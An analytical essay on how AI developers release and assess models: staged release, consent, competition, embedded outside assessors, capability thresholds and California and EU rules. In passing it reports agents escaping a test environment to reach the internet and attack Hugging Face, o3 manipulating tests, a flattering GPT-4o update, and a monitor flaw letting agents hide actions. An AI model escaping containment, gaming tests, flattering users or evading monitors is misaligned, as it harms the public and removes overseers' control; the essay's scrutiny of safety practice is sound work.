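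The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system decides to stop the model. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, the model has ten minutes and 35 seconds to act, and faster detection would help much more than faster shutdown. OpenAI says a monitor detected the internet access in September, but training still paused for 11 days because the company had to find and close other ways out before resuming.

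## Is staged release adequate safety practice?

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019. In February that year it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. According to The Decoder, OpenAI worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale.

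OpenAI could not have rolled the model back after publishing the weights, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. The stages gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse of each version before a more capable one became permanently available. When it published the full model, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

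In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which makes a general case for releasing models as they are developed. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. It argues that running weaker systems in the real world is the best preparation for stronger ones, because what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice. Gradual progress would also give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It said it would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

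In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described one such limit, arguing that with systems far more capable than AGI, "we can't just be reactive". It proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the argument for staged release on a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, developers could prepare only by treating present systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

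Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage argued that the 2019 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned. He also objected that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on people who wanted caution, so that a company could keep releasing models until somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

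Brundage has the better case about 2019. OpenAI could not have known in advance that there would be no serious misuse, so the lack of it doesn't show that the caution was excessive. A nine-month delay to check a risk can be sensible even if the risk turns out to be small. His point about the burden of proof matters more today, because a company can call its practice iterative deployment whether it gathers evidence before releasing a model or releases the model to gather evidence.

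OpenAI has also defended wide access as a safety measure. In 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the future would be safer if power were "broadly distributed", because more people could then help society withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts instead of stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The comparison also supports their critics' case, since seat-belt laws came decades after mass car ownership and many people died in the meantime.

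Altman has since become less confident in the industry's approach. In November 2026 he said it "would be very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today.

### Consent and slow harm

Learning from use exposes people to a model before its developer has found all its faults, and most of those people never agreed to take part in a test. California legislators raised this objection on behalf of children in a 2025 bill, AB 1064. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, the bill's findings called children's use of companion chatbots without adequate protections a "reckless social experiment". Attorney General Rob Bonta supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

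No set of tests covers everything people will ask, so the first users of any new version will discover things its developer didn't know. A small trial limits how many people this affects, which is a good argument for staged release but doesn't justify running trials without telling users. Companies often let users choose how their data is used rather than which model version they use. Cursor's Privacy Mode, for example, stops the company from training on a programmer's code but does not let the programmer stay on an older checkpoint.

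Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly and in public, as the flattery did in April 2025, and much less well when harm develops over months of private conversation. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The states allege that the chatbot encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves, while appearing agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve the model.

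Better models protect future users but cannot undo a death. OpenAI can fairly answer that a few days of testing before release would also have missed harm that takes months to develop. Finding such harm requires measuring the right thing over a long enough period of use. The month-long experiment that OpenAI and MIT ran with ChatGPT users was a better attempt at this than a test of which version brings more users back the next day.

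Favourable numbers can also hide a fault, as they did when OpenAI chose the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Mowshowitz proposed letting hands-on testers veto a launch. OpenAI promised to give testers' views more weight, which will help only if the testers have enough time and influence.

### Whether small steps stay small

OpenAI's argument also assumes that each model is similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz calls this assumption far too strong. He thinks AI has already gone through several sudden changes, and that many current trends in models' behaviour would reverse once the models became capable enough. If he is right, years of experience with obedient models could mislead developers about the next one.

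Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 give this objection some support. They concern perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, L:

L = −(1/N) × the sum of log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. If L uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the values for L, from which the last column follows:

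| Model or range | L | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Prediction improved by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open problems, so a small change in what developers measure can accompany a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI has named the next range in advance, and might argue that this makes the changes partly predictable. But it has predicted only when new abilities will appear, and a developer needs to know what those abilities will be to choose the right safeguards.

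Small changes can also add up without any sudden jump. For example, each of Cursor's frequent checkpoints could be slightly worse than the last without anybody noticing until the total decline was large.

Small steps have an advantage, because the cause of a problem is easier to find when only one thing has changed. OpenAI's April 2025 update was hard to diagnose partly because it combined several changes. Periodic reviews can catch gradual drift that comparisons between consecutive versions miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of individual models, using their most capable internal models at the time. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of product release dates.

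### Competition, and harm before release

A careful developer can make the stages of a release long enough to find problems, but a competitor's launch gives the developer a reason to shorten them. METR raised this concern in 2025 after testing o3 for OpenAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than the earlier model o1, but still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

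Companies sometimes accept delays. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too, while even Anthropic's safety standards remain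 "woefully inadequate".

Longer public stages would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. One of the two models involved had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In his November lawsuit, Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

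That reply concerns fairness more than safety. OpenAI's better answer is that developers can also stage internal use. It did this with its long-running model, and the limited access exposed faults that tests had missed. This applies staged release at an earlier point, but it depends on containment, because an agent that gets out of a test environment can affect people who are not users and never agreed to any trial.

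### Other ways to release a model

Opt-in testing groups address consent directly. In 2025 OpenAI promised to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. Volunteers know the model is unfinished and may look for faults, so they could be good at spotting oddities such as goblin metaphors. Their experience is a poorer guide to how often a fault would affect the public, because enthusiasts use chatbots differently from everyone else. People who are especially vulnerable to a chatbot's influence may also be least able to judge the risk when they volunteer.

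Another option is to let users keep a fixed version. A business whose software depends on a particular answer format could then test an update before switching. But a fixed version also keeps its faults. Many users were attached to GPT-4o, which families blame for deaths. A company could offer each version for a stated period and reserve the right to withdraw it sooner for safety reasons, although this would give users less stability than a guaranteed fixed version.

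Longer limited trials offer more protection to a service of ChatGPT's size. A trial involving 1% of the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025 would include 5 million people. Suppose that an update seriously harms one user in 10,000 over three months. A full release would harm 50,000 people, while the trial would harm 500, which should be enough for a developer looking for the harm to notice it.

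More users cannot make up for a shorter trial. A one-week test on 100 million people can measure the effects of one week's use very precisely, but not the effects of three months' use. But long trials delay repairs, so a company would need an exception for urgent fixes. A company that updates its models every few weeks would also often be testing a version it was about to replace.

Companies could also require evidence of safety before each release, as OpenAI now proposes to do with safety cases. This would reverse the burden of proof that Brundage criticised, because the company would have to show that a model was safe enough before moving to the next stage. But outsiders would still have to trust the company if it wrote the argument, supplied the evidence and judged whether that evidence was sufficient.

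### Outside assessors

Companies have long used outside testers to give their evaluations some independence. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. These testers usually saw a model shortly before release and had little access to the company's training records or internal systems.

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI had already tried a limited version. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined its systems for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations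 had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a larger pilot with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it | Four months, with restricted contact with staff |
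| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR will have access to checkpoints, sampled outputs and monitoring records from the RL run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. It could therefore find out when a misbehaviour appeared during training, which is important information that OpenAI's accounts of failed updates seldom include.

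Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will ask, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. There is some reason to suspect that it might, because Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. But Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of the text, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce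 says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics consider this a retreat from Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm it.

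NPR reports that Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

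Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each one different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses, but the published terms support much of this criticism. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. AI companies also worry that assessors could take trade secrets to rivals. That is a good reason for confidentiality rules and some redactions, but once those rules are in place, it is a weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor may interview.

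Even with better access, outside researchers may have too little time to analyse the evidence themselves, and their findings may arrive late. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than people. Apollo Research's team will spend four months inside OpenAI, which may release many updates in that time, so the team's findings may be more useful for judging how OpenAI trains and monitors models than for deciding whether to release a particular one.

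### Limits before a model is built

OpenAI's latest proposal would make developers stop at each capability threshold and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a more capable model. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published it on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond people's understanding. The essay therefore proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

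The first threshold would be whether people can still monitor a model. Brockman warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective as the model does more of its computation without writing it down. Pachocki suggested that developers might have to create a successor to this monitoring before going further.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different training and test data, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Reasoning also makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. This is a serious weakness in a limit on models trained by RL, because a company could teach the same pre-trained model to reason much better, making it able to do more dangerous things without crossing a perplexity threshold. The other evaluations would have to detect that change.

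Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's new essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from tests on its private code. OpenAI proposed an international inspector in 2023, but the new essay gives governments no specific role.

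Amodei published his own proposals for legislation the same day. Public agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block their training or deployment. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait, which amounts to a staged release within the company. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic is observing the wait, and that the company itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

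### When the law requires a new assessment

Any rule that requires evidence before release must also specify how large an update has to be to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI therefore decides which of its own updates qualify, although the public can see the criteria it says it uses.

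SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and RL. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model after an update that used another 2 × 10²⁵. For a model already above the threshold, the amount of computing used in an update does not by itself determine whether the modification is substantial.

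The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. Even a large RL update therefore does not normally create a new model, and the provider's obligations continue throughout. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must explain why each model's risks are acceptable and update that explanation when a change materially undermines it.

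The Code's examples of changes that can require a new assessment include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer. A company could therefore have to reassess a model even if its weights have not changed. If it makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the update. A routine edit to a system prompt would usually not require a new assessment, but giving an agent access to a company's internal systems might.

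The Code also deals better than SB 53 with a long series of small updates. Signatories generally have to send regulators a new report on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. Because the developer has to ask whether its last explanation still holds, it should count all the changes since then, even if each was minor. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer should compare an update with the previous version or with the last one it reported on.

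Under a separate test in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. The test matters to companies such as Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's open model.

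Neither SB 53 nor the Code would necessarily have stopped OpenAI's flattering update. SB 53's risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The Code covers harmful manipulation, but mainly as a large-scale danger to society. A model that tells millions of people their business ideas are brilliant could harm many of them without meeting either description.
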